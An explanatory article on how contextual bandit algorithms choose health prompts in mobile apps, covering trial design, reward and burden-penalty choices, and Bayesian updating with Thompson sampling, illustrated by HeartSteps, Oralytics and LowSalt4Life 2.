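# Contextual bandits in mobile health: how apps choose messages for each user, and what users should be told and asked

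## What a just-in-time intervention is and what a contextual bandit adds

Mobile health (mHealth) is the use of phones and wearable devices to support people's health between clinic visits. Much of it consists of short prompts, such as a suggestion to take a walk, a reminder about a tablet or a question about cravings. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a programme that varies the timing, type or amount of such support with the person's state and surroundings. Experts usually write a JITAI's rules before launch and don't change them afterwards. Some newer programmes use an algorithm, usually a contextual bandit, to revise the rules while people use the app. A contextual bandit chooses an option to suit the circumstances, records the result and adjusts its later choices.

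Owen, an invented user, drinks most evenings and wants to stop at two drinks. At 6 pm, about when he leaves work, his app either sends him one message asking him to plan the evening ahead or sends nothing. At 5.30 pm the app asks him to rate his stress from 0 to 10, and each morning it asks how many drinks he had the evening before. Short questions like these, which people answer in the course of ordinary life, are called ecological momentary assessment (EMA).

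### The parts of the intervention

Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, break an adaptive intervention into six components, and Owen's app has all of them. The decision point is 6 pm, when the system decides whether to send a message. The intervention options are the planning message and silence. The tailoring variables are the facts that may affect the decision, which here are his stress score, the day of the week and last night's drinks. A decision rule connects the variables to the options, for instance "if stress is 7 or more, send the message; otherwise send nothing". The proximal outcome is the short-term effect the message is meant to have, here an evening with no more than two drinks. The distal outcome is the long-term goal, which for Owen is drinking less a year from now and being healthier for it.

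A JITAI can improve the proximal outcome without improving the distal one. Deliu and colleagues point out that a JITAI directly targets only the proximal outcome and relies on an expert's belief that the two are linked. If Owen starts drinking at lunch but drinks little or nothing in the evening, the app will record repeated successes.

The timing of an intervention depends on a person's vulnerability and receptivity. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines a state of vulnerability as one in which a person is susceptible to a bad outcome, and a state of receptivity as one in which the person is able or willing to take in support and use it. Owen is vulnerable on a Friday after a bad day, and he is receptive while he waits for a train with his phone in his hand. The two states don't always coincide. Owen is most vulnerable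 once he is in a loud pub, where he probably won't read anything.

Designers turn part of receptivity into a hard rule called availability. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes how HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, sends no suggestion to someone who is driving or already walking, and lets users silence it for up to 12 hours. Vulnerability is harder to detect. Two thirds of the substance-use JITAIs for young people covered in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* relied on users' own reports of their substance use, and only one study used a skin sensor to detect stress. An app that depends on self-report would miss Owen's stress on evenings when he is too stressed to answer the 5.30 question.

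### Four ways to choose the 6 pm message

Programmes differ most in how they set the decision rule, which is generally called a policy. A policy can be fixed or learned, and it uses the information the system has to choose an action or to assign probabilities to the possible actions.

Owen's app could choose at random, for example by sending the message with a probability of 40% each evening. He would then get about three a week, with a message as likely on a quiet Monday as on a bad Friday. Some of these messages would be wasted on Owen, but the randomness allows a fair comparison between evenings with a message and evenings without one. An occasional prompt in a state where a strict rule would send nothing may also help to keep people engaged, according to *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026).

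An expert could write a fixed rule, such as sending a message on Fridays and Saturdays if stress is 7 or more. One advantage is that Owen's doctor could read the rule and object to it. But behavioural theory rarely establishes which message to send at which moment, and *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason for using data instead. Fixed rules also become outdated as users and their habits change, as *Key Concepts in Online Learning and Decision Making for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions* notes. Suppose Owen can resist on Fridays once he has a plan, but slips on Tuesdays, when his partner works late. The rule would never send him a message on a Tuesday.

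An app could decide when to send a message by predicting risk. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of an app that prompts a person in recovery when a relapse score crosses a threshold. Suppose Owen's model correctly puts his chance of going over the limit without a message at 70% on Fridays and 40% on Tuesdays, and the app sends a message whenever that chance is above 60%. It will send messages only on Fridays. But suppose a message lowers the Friday risk only to 68%, because his colleagues are already ordering, and would lower the Tuesday risk to 25%. The app then sends the message on the evening when it helps less, even though the model's predictions are accurate.

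Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, put this distinction into a formula. They split the expected result of an action *a* in a context *s* at time *t* into two pieces:

expected reward = *g*ₜ(*s*) + *f*(*s*, *a*), where *f* = 0 if the action is "do nothing".

The baseline *g* is how Owen would do without a message, and *f* is the difference the message makes. The best action depends only on *f*. A risk model estimates *g*, so a high risk score is no evidence that a message will help. The score can still be useful as a tailoring variable, since *f* may vary with risk.

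A learned policy estimates *f* by experimenting. Owen's app would send the message on some Fridays and some Tuesdays, hold it back on others, and compare the mornings after. In time it would send more on Tuesdays. Some of his evenings would therefore be partly experiments, and the evidence would build slowly. By the usual sample-size formula, a conventional trial would need about 150 evenings with the message and 150 without to reliably tell a 40% chance of slipping from a 25% one, and Owen has 52 Tuesdays a year. A learning algorithm can act on much weaker evidence than a trial requires. It can also use evidence from other users, which is called pooling, but both methods can lead to wrong decisions.

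### The bandit loop

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who has to find out which pays best while spending as little as possible on the others. The earliest work on the version with context, in 1979, was intended for clinical trials. The method became popular through advertising and news. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used it to pick stories for Yahoo's front page. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, their algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that used no information about the reader.

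The loop that they describe carries over to Owen almost unchanged:

1. At 6 pm the algorithm observes the context: Tuesday, stress 5, two drinks last night.
2. It chooses an action, the message or nothing.
3. The next morning it receives a reward, the number that it tries to raise. Here that is 1 if Owen reports two drinks or fewer and 0 if he reports more.
4. It updates its estimates and waits for the next 6 pm.

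The algorithm receives only the reward for the action it chose. Suppose that over nine Tuesdays, Owen kept to his drinking limit on four of the five when the app sent a message and two of the four when it didn't, giving running averages of 80% and 50%. Tonight the app sends the message and Owen has four drinks, which is over his limit, so the first average falls to four out of six, or 67%. The second average stays at 50% because nobody can observe what he would have drunk without the message.

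Because this half of the data is missing, a bandit cannot simply follow the better average. Suppose Owen's first Tuesday with a message went badly and his first without one went well, so the averages are 0% and 100%. The average for silence now includes a success and can never fall back to 0%, so an algorithm that always chose the higher average would never send him a Tuesday message again. Exploration, which means choosing actions other than the current best guess in order to learn about them, prevents this. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are two common methods of exploration. Acting on the best guess is called exploitation. Researchers measure the total reward lost while learning as regret, which is the reward that the best choices would have produced minus the reward that the algorithm's choices did produce.

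Rabbi, Klasnja and colleagues, in *Optimizing mHealth Interventions with a Bandit*, show how fast such learning might go. They simulated a user whose app shows five of ten activity suggestions each day, chosen at random for two weeks and by a bandit for the next six. In the last two weeks, the most useful suggestion, a walk with a friend or a dog, appeared on an average of 13.8 days out of 14, and a useless one about swimming laps on 2.4. Random choice would have shown each on about seven. The bandit did worse where the differences were small. It showed yard work slightly more often than taking the stairs, although the stairs were worth a fraction of a minute more, a difference that hardly matters to the user. Unlike real users, the simulated user never got bored.

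Bandits in health also have much less data to learn from than those in news. A web portal gets millions of clicks, each within seconds, whereas Greenewald and colleagues expect a mobile health study to collect data at only a few hundred decision points, with much of it noisy or missing. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) nevertheless lists bandits that have chosen activity suggestions in HeartSteps, messages for people with diabetes in the DIAMANTE trial, and the content and timing of mental health texts.

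### What a bandit leaves out

A contextual bandit treats each evening's context as something that simply arrives. Today's message may change how Owen feels about tomorrow's, and the algorithm makes no allowance for that. Full reinforcement learning does. It aims to maximise a sum that runs into the future,

*R*ₜ + *γR*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*R*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *R* is the reward at each decision point and the discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A bandit is the case in which *γ* is 0.

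Suppose tonight's message raises Owen's chance of keeping to his limit by 10 percentage points, but irritates him enough to lower it by 3 points on each of the next five evenings. The bandit sends it because it counts only tonight's effect. An algorithm with *γ* at 0.9 counts the later losses as 11 points and does not send it. With *γ* at 0.5, it counts them as about 3 points and sends it. The decision therefore depends on *γ*, which somebody has to choose, and *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* notes how little guidance there is for choosing it in mobile health.

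Habituation is the weakening of a person's response as messages repeat. Liao and colleagues report strong evidence from the first HeartSteps study that activity suggestions had less effect the longer people were in the study. They also explain that planning far ahead does not easily solve this problem, because a *γ* close to 1 makes estimates noisy and learning slow, and users may leave before the algorithm learns to choose well.

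Their own algorithm, built for the second HeartSteps study, is a compromise. It keeps a running "dosage" of recent suggestions, which it multiplies by 0.95 at each of the day's five decision points and raises by 1 if a suggestion has gone out since the previous point. One suggestion's contribution to the dosage therefore halves in a little under three days. A plain bandit would favour sending whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but this one compares the benefit with a threshold that represents how much another message at the current dosage would reduce later benefits. Many recent systems take a cruder approach, according to *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), keeping a bandit and adding recent dosage to the context by hand. That seems reasonable for a programme of a few weeks, but over a year, with a user who can mute the app for good, the neglected later effects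 have more time to add up.

### The micro-randomised trial

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person once, to the app or to a comparison group, and shows whether the whole package worked on average. It cannot show whether the 6 pm message had an effect, or on which days. To answer such questions, Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomised trial (MRT), in which researchers randomise each participant again at every decision point. The 40% coin in Owen's app would be an MRT if a research team ran it across a group of users. The basic estimate would be the share of good evenings after a message minus the share after silence. The team could then split the estimate by weekday or stress, or check whether the effect fades over time.

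The worked example in their paper is HeartSteps. The plan was to randomise activity suggestions five times a day for 42 days, or 210 times per person, with a 40% chance of a suggestion each time to limit the burden. Because the design compares participants with themselves as well as with others, they calculated that 43 people would be enough to detect a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation) with 80% power, even if participants were available only half the time. The design can also compare kinds of message. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, randomises participants again at each mealtime to one of three types of reminder.

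Researchers ran MRTs before building learning systems because a bandit has nothing to learn if a message has no effect in any context, and an MRT can show this before anyone builds one. If the message does have an effect, the MRT data can be used to set up the algorithm. The first HeartSteps study was an MRT with 37 sedentary adults. Liao and colleagues used its data to choose their algorithm's variables, set its starting estimates and build simulated users for testing it. They then used the algorithm in a 90-day trial for people with raised blood pressure.

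The same sequence is now under way with heart patients. In the ADAPT trial, people in cardiac rehabilitation wear an activity tracker for about three months, and twice a day the HeartSteps app decides at random, with even odds, whether to send an activity suggestion. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes using the ADAPT data to build a simulator for a forthcoming trial and to set its algorithm's starting estimates. That algorithm learns separately for each participant and, unlike a bandit, estimates how today's suggestion will affect later days.

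## Defining the decision: when to act, what to send, what to know and what to reward

Before randomising messages or training an algorithm, a team must decide when the system will make decisions, what it can send, what data it will have at that moment and which number it is meant to increase. These choices are hard to undo in a registered clinical trial. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls them a "one-way door" because changing the algorithm mid-trial would put the trial's validity at risk.

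One example is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Each participant gets an electric toothbrush whose sensors record how long and how hard they brush, and an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt to their phone. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each.

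### How often to decide

Twice a day, an hour before each participant's self-reported usual brushing times, Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt. This gives 140 decision points over 70 days. The team chose these times because it expected a prompt to have the most influence shortly before brushing. The schedule also makes it clear which decision to credit, since the toothbrush records brushing between one decision point and the next. If someone brushes twice in that time, only the first session counts.

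People can take a walk at almost any hour, so HeartSteps has five decision points a day. More decision points give the app more chances to help and more data to learn from, but they also interrupt users more often, and the effects of consecutive messages begin to overlap.

Fixed times can stop working when habits change. If a participant says at enrolment that she brushes at 11 pm but later starts going to bed at half past nine, her evening prompts will arrive after she has brushed. A team can instead let an event trigger the decision. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure to eat less salt. When the phone's location data show that a participant has arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant, the system decides whether to send a notification.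 Few of these decision points are badly timed, but the team expected only two to four a week. At three a week, a participant would have about 30 decision points in 70 days, compared with 140 in Oralytics. Partly because there are so few decision points, and partly because each update costs money, the algorithm revises a participant's sending probabilities only twice, after two months and after four.

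### What the system can send

Oralytics has two actions, sending a prompt or sending nothing. The prompts come in four types: a chance to win a gift for oneself, a chance to win one for a favourite charity, feedback on recent brushing, and educational information. The algorithm does not choose among these types. The app keeps a record of what it has sent so that people rarely see the same message twice.

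A system that also chose the type of prompt would have five options. If it tried them equally often, each participant's 140 decision points would give 28 trials of each, compared with 70 for a simple choice between sending and not sending. But with the simpler design, the algorithm learns only the effect of an average prompt. If feedback helps someone and charity gifts put her off, it will estimate a small benefit without detecting either effect.

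Including "send nothing" as an option gives people a rest and provides the comparison needed to tell whether a message helps at all. Rabbi and colleagues tested activity suggestions in a simulated app that showed five every day, so the bandit could learn which suggestions were best but not whether the user would have done as well with none. Sending nothing is a poor option where a missed message could do harm, as with a reminder that a doctor has asked for. In that case, the team might let the algorithm choose only the wording or the time.

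The Oralytics team also kept the algorithm's probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%, so that the data would support comparisons after the trial. A participant could therefore expect a prompt about every two and a half days, even if the data showed clearly that prompts did nothing for her.

### What the system knows

The Oralytics algorithm uses four inputs at each decision point: whether it is morning or evening, how well the participant has brushed over the past week, what share of recent decision points led to a prompt, and whether she opened the app the day before. The brushing and prompt figures are weighted averages over the last 14 decision points, with the latest counting about two and a half times as much as the oldest.

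The list is short because each extra variable gives the algorithm more to estimate from the same noisy data, and because data that arrive after a decision cannot inform it. The team originally wanted the evening decision to depend partly on that morning's brushing. But in the early design, the algorithm received the brushing data only if the participant opened the app in between, and the team did not expect most people to do that.

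In the system used in the trial, the toothbrush sent its data straight to a server, but a related problem remained. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the phone picks up new decisions only when the user opens the app. The server therefore drew up a full 70-day schedule every day. It used current data for the current day. For the rest of the next two weeks, it used the last known brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After that, it gave each decision point a 50% chance of a prompt. As a result, the people who opened the app least got the least tailored prompts. Staff texted anyone who had not opened the app for five days, and phoned if another five days passed.

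LowSalt4Life 2 uses the time of day and week, the weather, the participant's situation as the phone classifies it (such as shopping or working out), and whether she has opened the app in the past week. Collecting this information takes no effort from her, but it means the phone tracks where she goes, which some people will mind more than answering a question.

Trella and colleagues checked whether the Oralytics variables helped by comparing what the algorithm learned in the trial with 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in the situation under study. The algorithm learned that a prompt helped in the evening if the participant had been brushing badly (an average of about 28 seconds), had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It learned that a prompt did not help in the morning if the participant had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received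 prompts at 45% of recent decision points and had opened the app. In a third situation, an apparent benefit was no larger than chance would produce. The algorithm's starting estimates, which came largely from a pilot with nine people, had been the opposite, with a gain of 53 seconds for people who had opened the app the day before and none for everyone else.

### What the system is rewarded for

The Oralytics reward begins with a measure of brushing quality:

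*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

Here *B* is the number of seconds of brushing and *P* the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 gives the algorithm no reason to encourage over-brushing. The reward subtracts a cost for burden:

*R* = *Q* − *C*

If the system sends nothing, *C* is 0. If it sends a prompt, *C* is the sum of two penalties:

- 80, if the participant's weekly brushing average is above 111 seconds and she received prompts at more than half of recent decision points;
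- 40, if she received prompts at more than 80% of them, however well she brushes.

The 111-second figure was the median brushing time in an earlier study. Good brushers have the lower limit on prompts because the team believed they would tire of prompts sooner.

Ruth, an invented participant, has a weekly average of 120 seconds and has received prompts at 60% of recent decision points. In the morning, the system sends her a prompt. She brushes for 140 seconds and presses too hard for 15 of them, so *Q* is 125. She meets the condition for the first penalty but not the second, so *C* is 80 and the reward is 45. In the evening, the system sends nothing, she brushes for 100 seconds with no excess pressure, and the reward is 100.

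Ruth brushed better after the prompt, but the algorithm received less than half the reward. A prompt to her is worth sending only if it adds more than 80 seconds of brushing. If she would have brushed for 120 seconds anyway, the cap limits the gain to 60, so no prompt can make up for the penalty. There is no penalty for prompting someone who averages 50 seconds and has had just as many prompts, so a gain of 10 seconds is enough. The algorithm learns these thresholds only roughly, because its model assumes that the benefit of a prompt changes linearly with brushing and with recent prompts.

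### Why the reward is the main ethical choice

Decision points, actions and context limit what the system can do, and the reward determines what it optimizes for within those limits. Because a learned rule doesn't exist yet at launch, the closest thing a dentist can review is the reward. The algorithm will also worsen anything the reward leaves out if doing so raises the total reward.

The team tuned the two penalties to produce the most brushing over the whole trial. By that measure, the system would succeed even if Ruth came to hate the prompts, as long as she kept brushing well. A team that valued her peace of mind for its own sake would set the penalties higher, and brushing data could not show which team was right.

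The choice of penalties also affects which users benefit most. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated the trial with many pairs of penalties and scored each pair by the brushing of both the average participant and the participant at the 25th percentile. When prompts quickly lost their effect, the average participant did best with a substantial penalty for prompting good brushers. The participant at the 25th percentile did best with no such penalty, since participants at that level almost never brushed well enough to incur it. The team chose values in between, which is a reasonable compromise but depends on a judgement about how to weigh benefits to different users.

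Technical limits also determined some of the choices. The team first wanted to reward a fuller measure of brushing quality, but that required people to plug in the toothbrush's dock and stand near it, which is awkward in a shared bathroom, so the first design used brushing time. Better sensors later allowed the team to subtract excess pressure. The team left out data on which parts of the mouth a person had brushed because they were available for only about 82% of sessions in a pilot, so brushing only the front teeth for two minutes earns the same reward as brushing all of them for two minutes.

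### App opens, behaviour or health

A team can reward an easily recorded action such as opening the app, the behaviour it wants to change, or the health outcome that the behaviour should improve. In LowSalt4Life 2, the algorithm receives a reward of 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant, and 0 otherwise. Gonzalez and colleagues would have preferred to reward low-salt choices, but no sensor detects them. The team judged that asking questions at every meal would burden people and produce missing or unreliable answers. Laboratory tests of salt intake can't be tied to a single meal.

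App opens can be a misleading reward even when every open is genuine. Suppose a participant queues alone for lunch from Monday to Thursday, opens the app after half of the notifications she gets then, and orders her usual soup anyway. On Fridays she eats with friends and opens the app only one time in ten, but on three Fridays in ten the notification itself reminds her to skip the soup. An algorithm that maximises opens will send most of its notifications from Monday to Thursday, when they don't change what she eats, and few on Fridays.

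The link between opens and behaviour can also weaken over time. Gonzalez and colleagues expect that by the last month a participant who has learned to avoid salt may no longer need the app. She then earns the same reward of 0 as a participant who has given up, and the algorithm will tend to send both of them fewer notifications. The team accepted this because it was already worried about wearing people out. Fewer notifications are fine for the participant who has changed her habits, but they may leave the one who hasn't without enough support.

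Rewarding the behaviour itself, as Oralytics does, removes this problem but depends on accurate measurement. If Ruth spends the weekend at her sister's and uses another toothbrush, the system records four or five missed sessions and counts each one against the decision it made beforehand.

The long-term outcome matters most, but it makes a poor reward for an algorithm that has to learn during a trial. Seventy participants with 140 decision points each supply 9,800 brushing rewards, but they would supply only 70 measurements of gum health, all at the end, and nobody could tell which of a participant's 140 decisions had helped. Gum health also depends on diet, smoking and visits to the dentist, so the algorithm would often credit prompts for changes they didn't cause. The long-term outcome, or something close to it, is better used to check the reward. LowSalt4Life 2 rewards app opens, but its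 main question is whether participants with notifications eat less salt than those who have the app alone, so the trial will show whether opens rise without salt intake falling.

### Messages that wear out

A bandit does not account for how today's prompt affects later ones, so the Oralytics team considered full reinforcement learning. The team decided that 140 noisy decision points per person and a handful of variables were too little data to estimate how each prompt changes a person's later behaviour. It kept the bandit and added two partial remedies.

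Oralytics uses a recent-dose variable, the share of recent decision points that brought a prompt. This lets the algorithm learn that prompts do less for people who have just had many of them, and hold back once someone is tired of them, but it gives the algorithm no reason to avoid tiring them in the first place. The burden cost does that by subtracting a prompt's expected harm from the reward when the prompt is sent. HeartSteps makes a similar deduction based only on past messages, while the deduction in Oralytics also depends on how well the person is doing.

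In the reward-design simulations, the team made prompts lose some or all of their effect when a participant had received too many, and let the effect return if the system then held back for a week. Omitting the burden penalties gave the worst results in every version. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the simulated participants tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalties. The simulations therefore show that the penalties work if people behave as the team assumed when it wrote the formula.

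Trella and colleagues had planned to set both penalties at 100. Pilot participants who received more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. But the pilot had only nine participants, and its data also suggested that prompts made people brush less, which the team considered nonsensical. The team did not fully trust either result and lowered the penalties to 80 and 40. The exact figures may not matter much, since the best and worst settings in the final simulations differed by roughly three seconds of average brushing.

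A third remedy is to model the person's engagement directly. A dose variable counts the messages that the system has sent and takes no account of whether the person acted on them. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* treats engagement as a quantity *x* that changes from day to day. With a single kind of recommendation, the model is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a x*ₜ + *b u*ₜ + *c d*ₜ + noise

where *u* is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, *d* is 1 if the person follows it, *a* is the share of engagement that carries over to the next day, *b* is the effect of receiving a recommendation and *c* the effect of following it. The higher *x* is, the more likely the person is to follow the next recommendation.

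Suppose that sending a recommendation lowers engagement by 0.3 units (*b* = −0.3) and following it raises engagement by 0.5 (*c* = 0.5). Sending one then raises engagement on average only if the person has more than a 60% chance of following it. The app should keep sending recommendations to a motivated user, because each success builds the habit, but wait when a user is drifting away, because the same message would lower their engagement further. A burden penalty based only on the number of messages would treat the two users alike.

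The algorithm built on this model has been tested only in simulation, with artificial patients based on data from a trial about sitting less at work. Simpler methods did just as well for some patients, but among the patients each method served worst, the new algorithm lost a third to half as much reward as the next best method. The model also assumes that the app has an engagement measure for each person every day, taken from short daily questions, but people who are losing interest are the most likely to stop answering.

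### Who should get scarce human help

A study of people preparing to stop smoking found a case in which the later effects of a prompt were helpful, whereas the burden cost in Oralytics assumes they can only be harmful. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) followed 679 daily smokers and vapers through up to five sessions with a chatbot, which set them preparatory activities such as picturing the person they wanted to become. Between sessions, each person had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach. At the next session, they rated their effort on the activity from 0 to 10.

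A coach's message raised effort by only 0.08 points immediately, and the true effect may have been zero. But people who had received a message earlier in the programme put in 0.39 points more effort. A bandit that credits each message only with the next rating would miss nearly all of the benefit. The messages made no visible difference to whether people came back, since about 87% returned after the first session with a message and 86% without one. The study did not measure whether anyone stopped smoking.

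The team then used the data to simulate longer programmes. Sending everyone a message every time eventually gave an average effort of 6.97, compared with 6.32 with no messages. The best policy, which withheld messages from people in some states, did better still. So "send nothing" was worth including as an option here, even though the messages came from a sympathetic human.

Unlike an app's prompts, a coach's messages are limited by time, so writing to one client means not writing to another. Albers and colleagues imagine a coach, Hannah, who can write to about 60 of her 166 clients each day. Alice would benefit most from a message but is already doing well. Bob is struggling, but he would benefit less and doesn't like human feedback. Charlie would love a message, but Hannah thinks it would distract him.

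In the simulations, an algorithm that maximised total benefit favoured people who would benefit most, but also people who were already doing well and wanted feedback. Albers and colleagues set out alternatives from medical ethics. Hannah could treat everyone equally, for instance by lottery, put the worst-off first, reward people for their usefulness to society, or respect the wishes of those who don't want help. The reward can be a weighted combination of several of these.

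Suppose we score Alice 0.8 for expected benefit and 0.2 for need, and Bob 0.5 and 0.9. If benefit has a weight of 0.8 and need 0.2, Alice scores higher, 0.68 to 0.58. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, Bob scores higher, 0.66 to 0.56. Data on effort can improve the estimates of benefit but can't determine the weights. The researchers showed how different weights change who gets help, including weights based on the preferences of 449 participants. Asking users is better than leaving the weights to a programmer, although a majority of smokers might still vote for a rule that sends Bob messages he doesn't want.

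## How the algorithm picks a message

Once a team has defined the decision points, actions, context and reward, the algorithm uses the record of past evenings to set the probability of sending tonight's message. A statistical model estimates how much a message would add to the reward in the current context and how uncertain that estimate is. A selection rule then converts the estimate into the probability of sending the message.

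### A baseline and an effect

The simplest way to use context is to run a separate bandit for each context. Rabbi and colleagues describe an activity app with a bandit for each of four contexts (good or bad weather, on a weekday or a weekend). But five yes-or-no facts make 32 contexts, and a user with 140 decision points would have only four or five in each, on average.

Most systems use a linear model instead, which adds up the contribution of each fact:

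*R* = *α*·*x* + *A*(*β*·*z*) + *ε*

Here *R* is the reward, and *A* is 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. The list *x* holds the facts that predict the reward without a message, and *α* holds their weights. The list *z* holds the facts that change the effect of a message, and *β* holds their weights. A dot means multiplying each fact by its weight and adding up the results, so *α*·*x* is the baseline reward and *β*·*z* is the effect of sending a message. The noise *ε*, with variance *σ*², is the variation in reward that the other terms don't account for.

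To apply this model to Owen's 6 pm message, we can define his reward as his number of drinks with a minus sign, instead of a 1 or 0. The model might predict 3 drinks without a message, plus 1.5 on a Friday and 0.2 for each point of stress. It might also estimate that a message reduces his drinking by 0.8 drinks on most days but only 0.2 on a Friday. If his stress score is 5, the model predicts 4 drinks on a Tuesday, or 3.2 with a message, and 5.5 on a Friday, or 5.3 with a message. Only the estimated reductions, 0.8 and 0.2, affect whether to send the message.

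A fact can belong in the baseline list but not the effect list. In the first HeartSteps study, a person's step count in the half hour before a decision strongly predicted their count in the half hour after it, but not how much a suggestion added. Liao and colleagues therefore put recent steps only in the baseline list. Their effect list contains the recent dosage of suggestions, app use, location, and how much the person's activity at that time of day had varied over the past week.

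Longer lists can capture more differences between situations but take more data to learn. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated this trade-off for LowSalt4Life 2, the salt-reduction trial. A simple model assumed that a notification had the same effect in every context, and a complicated one included every pair of facts. The team's own model added a combination only when there were enough examples of it in the data. When the effect was the same everywhere, the simple model did slightly better than the others. When it varied a lot, the simple model did much worse than the other two. Leaving out real differences therefore did more harm than allowing for differences that didn't exist. The complicated model took more than 14 days per simulation, so the team could run it on only five simulated trials in each setting.

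The baseline is harder to get right than the effect because so much influences how people behave. Suppose office parties raise Owen's drinking in December, and no fact in *x* records them. If the app happens to send more messages that month, an ordinary regression will attribute some of the extra drinking to the messages. HeartSteps, Oralytics and several later systems avoid this through action centring, which replaces *A* with *A* − *π*, where *π* is the probability with which the app was going to send:

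*R* = *α*₀·*x* + *π*(*α*₁·*z*) + (*A* − *π*)(*β*·*z*) + *ε*

The middle term accounts for the average effect that the subtraction removes. If *π* is 0.76, then *A* − *π* is 0.24 on an evening with a message and −0.76 on an evening without one, which averages to zero when weighted by the probability of each. The parties can therefore be correlated with *A* − *π* only by chance. Liao and colleagues note that the estimate of *β* stays unbiased even when the baseline model is wrong, provided the effect model is right. This works only because the app chooses at random and records the probability.

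### Updating the estimate

To simplify the arithmetic, we can describe the effect with one unknown number, the gain, which is how many fewer drinks Owen has on an evening like tonight if he gets a message. We can also treat the baseline, the number of drinks the model predicts without a message, as known. Each evening with a message then gives one noisy measurement of the gain, which is the baseline minus the number of drinks he had.

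The algorithm starts with a prior, a normal distribution that describes what the team believes before Owen has supplied any data. It has mean *m*₀ and variance *v*₀. After *n* messages with an average gain of *ȳ*, the updated distribution, called the posterior, has variance *v* and mean *m*:

1/*v* = 1/*v*₀ + *n*/*σ*²

*m* = *v*(*m*₀/*v*₀ + *nȳ*/*σ*²)

Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1, so the team expects no effect but wouldn't be surprised by a drink either way. Suppose also that the noise variance is 4, so Owen's evenings typically differ from the forecast by two drinks. The first 4 messages bring an average gain of +1.0. Then 1/*v* is 1 + 4/4 = 2, so *v* is 0.5, and *m* is 0.5 × (0 + 4/4) = 0.5. The estimate is half the observed gain because this prior carries as much weight as four evenings.

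The next 12 messages have an average gain of −0.5. The average over all 16 is −0.125 and 1/*v* is 1 + 16/4 = 5, so the posterior has mean −0.1 and variance 0.2.

With several weights to learn, the same update uses lists and matrices:

*Σ* = (*Σ*₀⁻¹ + *σ*⁻² ∑ *φφ*ᵀ)⁻¹

*μ* = *Σ*(*Σ*₀⁻¹*μ*₀ + *σ*⁻² ∑ *φR*)

Here *φ* is the column of numbers that multiply the weights at one decision point, and the sums run over all past decision points. The weights have prior means *μ*₀ and posterior means *μ*. The matrices *Σ*₀ and *Σ* contain the corresponding variances and covariances. A covariance measures how the errors in two weights vary together.

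The prior matters most in the early weeks. Liao and colleagues built theirs from the first HeartSteps study. If a variable had a clear effect in that study, they used its estimated weight as the prior mean. Otherwise, they set the mean to 0 and halved the usual standard deviation, so that the variable would count only if a participant's data gave strong evidence for it. In the model that Trella and colleagues used for Oralytics, the standard deviation was about 62 seconds of brushing for the noise and 17 seconds for the prior on a prompt's general effect. By the calculation used for Owen, that prior carries as much weight as about 13 prompts.

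These formulas give an evening from two months ago the same weight as last night. Bandits assume that rewards stay stable, but Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* that this is rarely true of programmes that try to change behaviour. Owen's 16 results could come from a message whose gain was always near zero, or from one that worked until he got used to it. If the algorithm discarded the first 4 messages, the posterior mean would be −0.375 instead of −0.1. Some systems therefore give recent data more weight. LowSalt4Life 2 lets the effect of a notification differ between the first two months, the next two and the rest.

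### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling sends each message with the probability that sending is the better choice, given the data so far. At 6 pm the algorithm draws one value from the posterior for the gain and sends the message if the value is above zero. After 4 messages the posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so a draw lands above zero about 76% of the time. After 16 messages it has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.45, so the chance falls to about 41%.

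Zero is the right threshold if a message does no harm later. HeartSteps uses a higher threshold when a person has recently had many suggestions. If another message tonight would lead Owen to have 0.3 more drinks over later evenings, the algorithm would compare its draw with 0.3, and the chance of sending the message would fall from 76% to 61%.

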